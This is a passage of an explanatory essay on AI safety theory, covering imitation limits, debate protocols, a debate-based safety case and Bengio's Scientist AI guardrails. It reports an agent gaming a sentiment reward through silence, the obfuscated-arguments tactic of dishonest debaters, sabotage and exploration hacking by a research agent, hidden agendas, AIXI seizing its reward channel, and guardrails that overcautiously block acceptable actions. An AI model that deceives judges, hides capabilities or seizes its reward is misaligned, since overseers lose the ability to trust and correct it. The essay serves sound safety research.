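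More data helps very little. It helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Replacing the divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, makes the problem worse, because even with a perfect copy of the person, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward.

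The theorem is about an imitator that no computer can run, and $\Delta$ measures the length of the search program but not its running time. An imitator that considers only fast programs may exclude an exhaustive search for the best policy. It might still include a fast approximate planner, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral as the imitator. They trained an agent to play a teacher in 256-token conversations and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the 20-nat limit, the agent used much of its allowed divergence early to establish a pattern of saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned the agent a neutral reward of 0.5.

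With a budget of 10 nats, the agent partly succeeded in doing the same. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, this suggests that Mixtral assigns such silence a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that real teachers are silent that often after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated untrained Mixtral above the 20-nat agent in 89% of pairs and above the 10-nat agent in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower.

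This is decent evidence that a small budget can push an imitator into simple behaviour that few people would show, but much weaker evidence about dangerous plans. The study included only seven training runs, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one because the agent had learned too little. Silence is also simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one. While the true model is among those it is considering, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent's divergence from the cautious imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Sometimes no action satisfies the limit, and the agent has to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues don't know how to build a practical version. They suggest an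 ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible. Any such limit may also reduce what the agent can achieve. For example, curing malaria might require steps that no person would take.

### Usable numbers

The worked examples compare as follows. The figures for delegation assume $C=1$.

| Design | What the theorem limits | Example | Computation |
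|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Expected harm per choice | $10^{-4}$ at $q=0.01$ | About 100 samples per choice |
| Delegation | Discounted loss from the first step | 1% at a horizon of $4.6\times10^{16}$ steps | $N$ hypotheses per step, plus a policy for each |
| Pessimistic agent | Lifetime risk of causing $E$ first | 1% at $\beta=1-10^{-8}$ | No limit |
| Cautious imitator | Lifetime risk of losing the true model | $5\times10^{-9}$ in the restaurant example | Small there, no practical limit in general |

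Only the quantilizer combines a usable risk figure with a known and feasible amount of computation, and its figure depends on an estimate of the base risk. The pessimistic agent's bound does not account for computation. The agent must find the policy with the best worst case across nearly every model in an enormous class, which Cohen and Hutter say is tractable only when the class is very simple. The cautious imitator is computable if it considers only programs that run in linear time, but it would have to compare all of the roughly $10^{30}$ programs that are 100 bits long.

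Human time can be just as restrictive. At one minute per answer, the 487 questions in the restaurant example take about eight hours. In the delegation example, the theorem's upper limit, which holds with 98% probability, is about 800 million questions. Answering that many would take one advisor more than 1,500 years without a break. The real number may be far lower, as it was for the imitator, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

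## What changes when ideal debaters are replaced by limited ones?

Debate is a proposal for supervising capable AI systems with very little human time. Two systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, who may be much less capable than either. The first theoretical analysis, in 2018, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Experiments with people then revealed a dishonest tactic that works because real debaters are limited, and later theorems included those limits in their assumptions.

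### Debaters with unlimited computation

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train both agents by having them play this game many times. The approach depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

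To work out how much a judge could learn this way, they replaced the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve alone form the class P. If an agent can hand the judge a solution to check, the judge can also settle the problems in NP. For example, it is easy to check that a large number has a factor below a million once somebody names the factor. If Alice makes a statement $x$, Bob replies with $y$, and the judge $H$ then decides about question $q$, Alice can win exactly when

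$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1 .$$

With optimal play, the first debater wins a two-statement debate if there is a statement she can make that survives all possible replies. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" to this condition. The theorem is that, if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play leads to the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

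Their example of counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a huge question. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many of the seven are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
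| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice's counts for the two halves must add up to her previous claim, so if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. After four rounds she has to defend the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge only needs to notice that 15 is $3\times5$. If she had said six at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply. For the numbers below $2^{200}$, the debate takes 200 rounds, and the judge does some addition and tests one number.

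The debaters' task is much harder, because they need the exact number of primes in every range they discuss. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for $n$-bit numbers, or about $10^{30}$ here. The theorem does not account for these steps.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They also worried that nearly optimal play might not be honest, and that training might cycle, with honest agents forgetting how to refute lies until one starts lying again. In their one experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing them. But the agents tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access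 to the judge, so the experiment approximated ideal play on a tiny problem.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates between humans, with human judges, about physics problems. They chose judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would be too hard for the judges to solve alone.

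Dishonest debaters could dodge questions, or use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning later. Barnes and Christiano dealt with these tactics by giving the debates a fixed structure and adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the time of an earlier statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part stood in for the copy. In theory, cross-examination also extends what ideal debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time.

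One tactic remained a problem after these changes. In what is called the obfuscated arguments problem, the dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument could be constructed for every physics question they had been studying. They hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, so the experiments are good evidence that the tactic exists but don't show how often it would work.

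An example from formal logic shows how a debater can hide a flaw. To defend a false claim $F$, Alice picks a statement $A$ that seems equally likely to be true or false. She then claims $A$, and also that $A$ implies $F$. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, whether or not $A$ is true. She can defend each claim the same way, using another statement that seems equally likely to be true or false. After 20 rounds of splitting, the argument has about a million steps, and exactly one is false. Bob knows that $F$ is false, but he can only guess which half to dispute in each round, so his chance of reaching the flaw is about one in a million. With unlimited computation, he would work out which statements are true and choose the false half every time.

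The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because many honest ones are long too. A dishonest Bob can also object to an honest argument by insisting there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater is limited, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw in it, or robust enough that a wrong conclusion would require many flaws. Polynomial-time debaters can establish only what a written argument of polynomial length can. This corresponds to the complexity class MA, a version of NP with a randomised checker, which is far less than PSPACE.

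### Writing out the whole argument

In the first repair, only the honest debater has limited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the judge can consult and the debaters can predict. Suppose fully checking an answer takes $T$ steps, some of which need human judgement. Alice writes out all the steps, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one.

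The honest debater needs on the order of $T\log T$ steps to win, however much computation the opponent has. The number of human judgements stays constant as $T$ grows. Obfuscation fails because Alice has to write down every step, and Bob has enough compute to check them all.

People's judgements vary, so a second theorem covers an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. The theorem assumes that changing each of these probabilities by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final result by at most $K\delta$, for some number $K$. The honest side then wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise this probability. The honest side needs on the order of $K^2T\log T$ steps, and the judge needs on the order of $K^2$ human answers. If $K$ is as large as $\sqrt T$, debate saves no human time compared with checking every step.

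A constant number of human answers can still be enormous. When Bob disputes a step that depends on human judgement, the published protocol has the judge collect $192d^2\log100$ answers, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. At $K=1$, that is about 20 million answers to settle one step. The theorem's headline figure hides this number, just as the bound for Levin search hides a factor of $2^{\ell}$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem by computer, with different constants, and much smaller ones may be possible.

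A more basic difficulty is that the honest debater has to write out every step of an argument that people could check. A capable system may reach an answer through shortcuts that no human could follow, and the checkable version may be vastly longer. If the longer version has $10^{15}$ steps and the system writes a million per second, writing it out takes more than 30 years. The theorem limits the honest debater's work relative to this longer version, so it doesn't limit how many times more work the debater does than a system that just gives the answer.

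Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced competition partly because the main theorems about a single prover convincing a judge fail when the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single prover and studies protocols in which both the prover and the judge work efficiently, even though the computation uses an oracle.

### Putting a probability on each step

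In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid writing out the full argument. Alice, the prover, still breaks claims into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to assign probabilities instead of finding a flaw.

At the start, Alice gives an answer and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then works as follows:

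1. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice receives a reward if these probabilities imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction she stated, and pays a penalty if it was wrong in the other direction.
5. She picks a subclaim for the next round.

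If Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.6 but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.8, Alice earns an average of 0.2 times that round's weight for having said "too low". The weights grow each round, so Bob can't gain by lying early and becoming accurate later. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain number is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't, but neither can find its factors. Suppose also that the number is the product of two different primes, so exactly one of them lies below its square root. Alice divides the range up to the square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have to say which. Now he can answer that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false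 one, which is consistent with his belief that the number isn't prime. If Alice can't locate the factor any better than he can, his estimates look right to her, and she can't gain an advantage.

But the same answer can defeat a true argument. If the number is prime, all ten claims are true, yet Bob can still say that exactly one is false. Each of his ten probabilities is off by only 0.1, but the conclusion they imply is completely wrong. If Alice doesn't have enough compute to search the intervals, nobody in the debate can tell the two cases apart.

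The theorem therefore assumes stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. For the ten intervals, $\rho=10$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so $\rho=4$ however many studies there are. The paper's first version defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

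The corrected theorem has a part for each debater, in a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims.

If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in her own argument and the argument is $\rho$-stable, she earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any Bob, however much computation he has.

**An honest Bob.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{P[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

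and he needs on the order of $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits. In each step, he may run Alice's own strategy. This part doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but shouldn't let a false answer win on average.

Together, these imply that if Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds nearly as well as he can, Alice's answer is wrong on fewer than a fraction $5\varepsilon$ of questions. This result requires that $\eta=\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ and that the assumptions about her arguments fail only very rarely.

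The three approaches limit the debaters in different ways.

| Setting | Honest side | Opponent | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate in 2018 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Optimal play |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial in the length of the full human-checkable argument | Unlimited | The honest side can write out that argument |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest Alice | Any fixed class of strategies | Unlimited Bob | A stable argument whose subclaims Alice can answer |
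| Prover-estimator debate, honest Bob | A bounded multiple of Alice's work | Alice, from the same fixed class | Bob responds to a fixed Alice |

The multiple in the last row can be very large. Suppose a question has 1,000 bits and the debate has ten levels, with each claim decided by a majority of three subclaims that all have the same truth value. Then $\rho$ is only 1.5. To keep errors below 5%, $\varepsilon$ has to be 0.01, and Bob's bound is about $10^{16}$ steps, ignoring the constant. The whole tree has only 59,049 endpoints, so checking them all would take far fewer steps. With the other settings unchanged, the bound becomes smaller than the tree only at about 118 levels, when both are around $10^{56}$.

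This is an upper bound for the most difficult Alice, and a real Bob might do well with much less. Prover-estimator debate also makes training more efficient in this example. If Bob picked subclaims at random, he would reach a single flaw about once in 59,049 debates. With prover-estimator debate, on the order of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, debates are enough for a useful training signal.

The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find Bob. It constructs him by starting with uniform probabilities and correcting them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, but each correction requires knowing the truth, which takes exponential computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can run this procedure. The theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists, so ordinary training would have to find him.

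### From equilibrium to a trained model

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one is for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

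They call their type of argument an "asymptotic guarantee", by which they mean that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. The ideal case here is perfect play in the debate game, rather than unlimited running time. Their case has four main claims:

- Training has brought the agent close to the best equilibrium of the game.
- Near that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
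- Continued training keeps the error rate below some $\varepsilon$ while the agent is in use.
- At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

A theorem about debate mostly supports the second claim. It also supports part of the first, by showing that debaters with limited computation can reach an equilibrium. The rest depends on how a particular model and the people around it behave.

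Limited debaters have to reach the equilibrium through training. Buhl and colleagues point out that an algorithm can quickly solve leader-follower games small enough to write out as a table, but they consider this weak evidence that training will find the equilibrium in debate, which is too large to write out that way. A model might also avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. Ruling out this behavior, called exploration hacking, requires what they call exploration guarantees, which nobody yet knows how to obtain. One idea is to hold Alice fixed and keep training her opponent, Bob. If her reward barely falls, she was probably not relying on Bob to hold back good objections.

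The human judgements at the end of each debate must also be free of large systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out during training, but the agent would learn to exploit a bias that judges share. Developers could check judgements against known answers in mathematics, though the results might not carry over to research questions that have no known answers. Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of stability blank.

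The experiments so far don't fill these gaps. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but not when they had little or no such advantage. Even with that advantage, the results depend on the experiment's design. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes two studies that used the same reading-comprehension questions, only one of which found that debate helped. The researchers who found a benefit attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who couldn't read any of the story, and letting judges ask questions.

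The last claim, about the harm that errors could do, depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose sabotage takes 100 bad actions, each run has 10,000 actions, and the error rate is 0.1%. That averages ten errors per run, which is too few for sabotage. But over 1,000 runs, the same average allows 10,000 errors, which could all fall in a single run. Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training to prevent this. Every action is subject to debate, and the developers retrain the agent at short intervals. The developers also use the final paper only if it passes several separate debates. These measures don't help against errors that the debates consistently miss.

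The last two claims fail where a few mistakes could be catastrophic, so the sketch is meant for low-stakes settings. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. They also planned to use a proof about prover-estimator debate as evidence before that protocol had been published. The error in the protocol's first main theorem suggests that a safety case should also allow for mistakes in its mathematics.

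*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly tried to justify a system once it exists. The criticism only partly fits the debate sketch, which was written to guide research before any such system existed and includes training during use. A developer could examine the sketch's central evidence, which is theory about the training method, before building the agent. But the developer could get evidence that training has reached the right equilibrium only after building it.

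## Does a design that becomes safer with more computation avoid the problem?

Debate loses part of its guarantee when the debaters can't compute everything, and BoMAI becomes safe only after a delay that nobody can bound. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design that they say becomes safer and more accurate as developers give it more computation. If they are right, the pressure to use more computation would also favour safety.

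### A predictor without goals

The design, called Scientist AI, is meant to explain and predict rather than to act. One part, the world model, generates theories (called world-models in earlier sections) that could explain the observed data. The other part, the inference machine, is a neural network that answers questions with probabilities, such as a 3% chance that a certain drug damages the liver. It predicts with a Bayes mixture of the theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior weight.

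The system has no memory between questions, and nothing in its training rewards it for what happens after it answers. Scientists could use it to choose the experiments that best separate competing theories. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will do harm and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

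The claim about computation rests on the training objective, which has a single best solution, the exact Bayesian posterior. Methods such as GFlowNets can train a network to sample theories in proportion to their posterior weight, without summing over all theories. The theories also supply synthetic examples for training the inference machine. Only computation therefore limits how closely the networks can approach the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* promises, in its online summary, "hard safety guarantees asymptotically" as computation increases.

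A design that becomes safer with more computation has a limit guarantee in computation, with the data held fixed. As computation increases, its conclusions approach what the data support, which may differ from the truth.

### A bound on the probability of harm

A guardrail needs a rule for when plausible theories disagree. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is.

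Suppose one theory has a posterior weight of 90% and gives an action a 2% chance of harm, while another has a weight of 10% and gives it a 50% chance. The average is 6.8%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 10% would allow the action. The cautious alternative is to use the theory with the highest product of weight and harm,

$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau\; w(\tau\mid D)\,h_\tau(x),$$

where $D$ is the data and $h_\tau(x)$ is the probability of harm from action $x$ under theory $\tau$. The products are 1.8% and 5%, so the guardrail uses the second theory's 50% and blocks the action.

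The paper's first result covers independent data, where every observation comes from the same distribution and doesn't depend on the others. If the true theory $\tau^*$ has a positive prior weight and no other theory makes identical predictions, then with probability 1 it eventually has the highest posterior weight and keeps it. From then on, $\tilde\tau$ can't have a higher weight than $\tau^*$. Since its product is at least as high, its probability of harm must be too:

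$$h_{\tau^*}(x)\le h_{\tilde\tau}(x).$$

The theorem doesn't give a time at which this begins. Suppose the truth is a fair coin and a rival theory gives heads a probability of 51%. Each flip favours the true theory by about 0.0003 bits on average, so if the rival's description is 100 bits shorter, it takes about 350,000 flips for the true theory's weight to match the rival's. Before then, the guardrail can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, it switches to the harmless theory once the dangerous one's weight falls below about 4%, even if the dangerous one is true.

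An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so the second result drops independence. The true theory may then never take the lead. But with probability at least $1-\delta$, its posterior weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. The guardrail can therefore keep a set of theories by the same rule as the cautious imitator, with $\alpha$ as the cut-off for a theory's relative weight. If $\alpha<\delta\,w(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

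$$h_{\tau^*}(x)\ \le\ \max_{\tau\in \mathcal I^\alpha} h_\tau(x)$$

for every action at every step, where $\mathcal I^\alpha$ is the set of theories that the guardrail keeps.

This finite-time bound applies from the first step, but it requires a very small $\alpha$. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ must be below $10^{-8}$. If the leading theory has a weight of 1%, the set may then contain up to about 460 million theories, and any one of them can block an action. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They also prove a simpler bound, which divides the highest product by $\delta\,w(\tau^*)$. With the same prior weight and $\delta$, a theory with a weight of 90% and a harm probability of 0.1% would bring that bound to 90,000, which is vacuous.

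A small $\alpha$ has a benefit that data can't provide. Correct records can't distinguish a theory that predicts harm from one that predicts only whether somebody records harm, as with BoMAI's models $\nu^\star$ and $\nu^\dagger$. A guardrail with a small $\alpha$ keeps both theories in its set. If the theory that predicts harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

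### Ten levers that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has a random selection from ten possible features, and the agent can see which features each lever has. A lever's average reward is the number of its features that belong to a subset unknown to the agent. Actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The episode also ends if the guardrail rejects every lever, and otherwise lasts 25 steps. There are $2^{10}=1024$ theories about which features are in the subset, and they start with equal weight.

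Over 10,000 episodes per setting, a guardrail that averaged over the theories prevented all deaths at low thresholds but allowed frequent deaths at higher ones. The cautious set rarely rejected anything when $\alpha$ was near 1, and the agent often died. When $\alpha$ was near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. Values in between gave results similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as restrictive as a cautious set with a low $\alpha$.

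Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is about 93%. Keeping the risk per episode to 1% would require a threshold of about 0.0004.

A calculation for the first step, which isn't in the paper, shows how many acceptable levers the guardrail rejects to keep the guarantee. The theorem gives a confidence above zero only if $\alpha$ is below 1/1024, and the set then starts with all 1,024 theories. The explosion limit, set at the expected average reward of the best lever, is about 4.1. At a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail accepts a lever only if it has at most two features, since all of its features might produce reward. Only 5.5% of levers qualify, although about 53% are really below the threshold. The guardrail therefore blocks about nine in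 ten acceptable levers, and in 57% of episodes it rejects all ten levers before the agent has done anything. Averaging accepts 38% of levers, but about a fifth of those are really above the threshold.

Later observations would rule out some theories, but an agent that can't act gets none. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions, as the pessimistic agent's mentor does.

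### Training on a finite budget

In the lever experiment, a computer could update all 1,024 theories exactly. But Scientist AI would have to use neural networks to approximate the posterior, and the harm bounds don't account for the approximation errors.

The most serious error is to miss a good theory altogether. Bengio and colleagues compare training to the search for every mountain in the world by someone who can barely see and has only an altimeter. The searcher can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. If training never finds the theory that gave a 50% chance of harm in the earlier example, both the average and the cautious estimate fall to 2%. Their partial remedy is to give the system every existing human scientific theory as a candidate.

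The networks may also find a theory but get its details or its weight slightly wrong. Developers could estimate the size of such errors and lower the guardrail's threshold to match, though this would block more harmless actions. This adjustment wouldn't help much with a missed theory, because an error estimate based on the theories found in training can't measure how much the others matter.

Scarce data makes overconfidence more likely. When two explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training may settle on either one, while the exact posterior gives weight to both. A partly trained network may not have this advantage of the Bayesian target. A commenter on the online summary objected that a very capable system might choose among several theories that all fit the data. The exact posterior rules this out because it fixes the weight of each theory, but it remains possible with an approximation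 that includes only some of the theories.

More computation doesn't guarantee improvement at every stage, either. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that a larger network will always perform better. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where they write that the error rate need not fall steadily at finite data or computation. They argue that confident mistakes become rare among the questions people ask, but that some may remain after any finite amount of training. An agent that wants a harmful action approved has a reason to look for the questions that still produce these mistakes.

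One argument for the design's safety becomes weaker as computation increases. The BoMAI thread raised the worry that a theory might predict well while hiding an agenda, and the 2025 paper gives two reasons why such theories should lose. Ten extra bits of instructions for the agenda reduce a theory's prior weight about a thousandfold, and planning a takeover uses computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. The second reason depends on scarce computation. The first is open to Wei Dai's objection to Cohen that a goal-directed reasoner might have a shorter description than the predictor it replaces. Bengio and colleagues say that this threat needs more research.

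### Agency per unit of computation

Another objection is that a system without goals may need much more computation to be equally useful. It arose in the online discussion after one commenter criticised the sharp distinction between agents and predictors. The commenter pointed out that a program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player as soon as somebody treats its outputs as moves.

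A reply replaced the line with a spectrum. At one end is a system trained on a company's stock price, taking many actions per second over several years. It would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Current reinforcement learning for language models is much lower on the spectrum because its tasks are shorter and less connected to the outside world. At the other end are systems whose training signal depends only on their outputs, not on what those outputs cause.

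Another commenter accepted that, for a fixed amount of computation, systems at the lower end would probably have much less agency. But agency is useful, so they would probably also have less ability, for instance at finding a cure for cancer. If developers need a certain level of ability to compete or satisfy customers, they have to make up the difference with more computation, which may bring more agency. The commenter didn't know which effect would be larger and thought it might depend on the level of ability.

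Suppose that agency grows with the square root of computation, and that the less agentic method produces 1% as much agency as the ordinary one at equal computation. If the less agentic method needs 100 times as much computation to reach the required ability, it has $0.01\times\sqrt{100}=0.1$ times the agency of the ordinary one, so it is still safer. If it needs a million times as much, it has ten times the agency. The two methods have equal agency when the less agentic one needs 10,000 times as much computation.

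Bengio and colleagues' papers imply that agency comes from the training signal, not from computation as such. More computation brings Scientist AI closer to the posterior, which encodes no preferences about what happens, so it should make the system safer. This is a good reply if training does approach the posterior at every scale that developers use, but it doesn't remove the overhead or the general competitiveness problem.

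Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2026 that their predictor could, in principle, recover everything a language model predicts, using the same architecture, data and computation. They describe this as an engineering requirement and haven't tested whether current training methods meet it. Even if the claim is true, a predictor that matches a language model at predicting text might still be worse than an agent at completing long tasks. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, so a developer would have to pay for the initial training again.

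Using Scientist AI only as a guardrail avoids some of this, because an ordinary agent then carries out the tasks. But according to the 2025 paper, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, since otherwise the agent could easily get around it. Many developers could run a check that takes as much computation as choosing the action, but few would check every action if each check took a thousand times as much.

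### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero on 3 June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported. LawZero started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio said it aimed to demonstrate the method first, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the most advanced systems.

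LawZero's main theoretical result since then is the 2026 paper, which specifies the training in more detail. Before training, a program rewrites ordinary text as records of who claimed what. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain website made this claim on a certain date. The predictor separately assigns a probability to the claim being true. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating the people it learns from. The paper sets requirements for the rewriting program but doesn't provide one.

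Its main theorem concerns the danger that training produces a predictor which systematically underestimates harm. At any training step,

$$P[\text{dangerous predictor}]\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} .$$

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their training loss and define $R_{\text{shell}}$ as the highest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits the factor by which training can multiply that fraction. The bound covers the ideal predictor and also half-trained ones, which the convergence argument does not cover.

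They argue that both factors keep the product small. A serious disaster would require many coordinated underestimates, which are rare among predictors with the same loss, and training never rewards a predictor for causing one. But the theorem assumes a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$, and they argue only informally that this limit is small. Suppose a disaster takes 100 underestimates, each with a probability of 1/2 in a randomly chosen predictor. If the underestimates are independent, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is about $10^{-30}$. Trained networks often make related errors, though. If one shared flaw, which training need not reward, causes all 100 underestimates in one training run out of a thousand, $C_{\text{bad}}$ has to be about $10^{27}$, and the bound is about one in a thousand.

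The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Its accuracy claims are still limit results, and the paper leaves corrections for finite data and computation to later work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) nevertheless says the paper shows that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. It also says that the case depends on assumptions, which the paper proposes experiments to test.

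On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had until then tried the necessary inference methods only on short theories in narrow domains. Larger tests could measure how fast the approximation improves with computation and how much computation the predictor needs to match an ordinary model.

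## What is analysis without resource limits good for?

Scientist AI starts from an exact Bayesian posterior and BoMAI from an exhaustive search, though nobody can carry out either computation. Researchers often start from such programs on purpose. Yudkowsky's article *Unbounded analysis* describes the method as working out how a program would behave with more computing power than is physically possible. He argues that anyone who can't state a program that solves a problem in principle is confused about what a solution has to do, and certainly can't solve the problem with limited computing power.

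Nate Soares of MIRI, in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), illustrates this with a computer the size of Jupiter that has to produce as much diamond as possible. An easier task would be to answer questions from an indestructible box that scores each answer. Programmers know how to do that by brute force. The program treats every Turing machine up to some size as a hypothesis about the box, discards those that contradict its observations, and gives the answers that the remaining ones predict will score highest. It never has to look inside a hypothesis. To make diamond, however, a program has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and keep track of them when the model switches from atoms to protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program this, even with unlimited computing power.

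The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan would probably be to open it and change the score. AIXI has the same problem, and Yudkowsky thinks its exact specification made the discussion productive. When people pointed out that AIXI would try to seize its reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. Similarly, BoMAI's design left nothing vague, so Cohen could write down the memory-cell model $\nu^\dagger$ and show that uneventful data would never count against the model.

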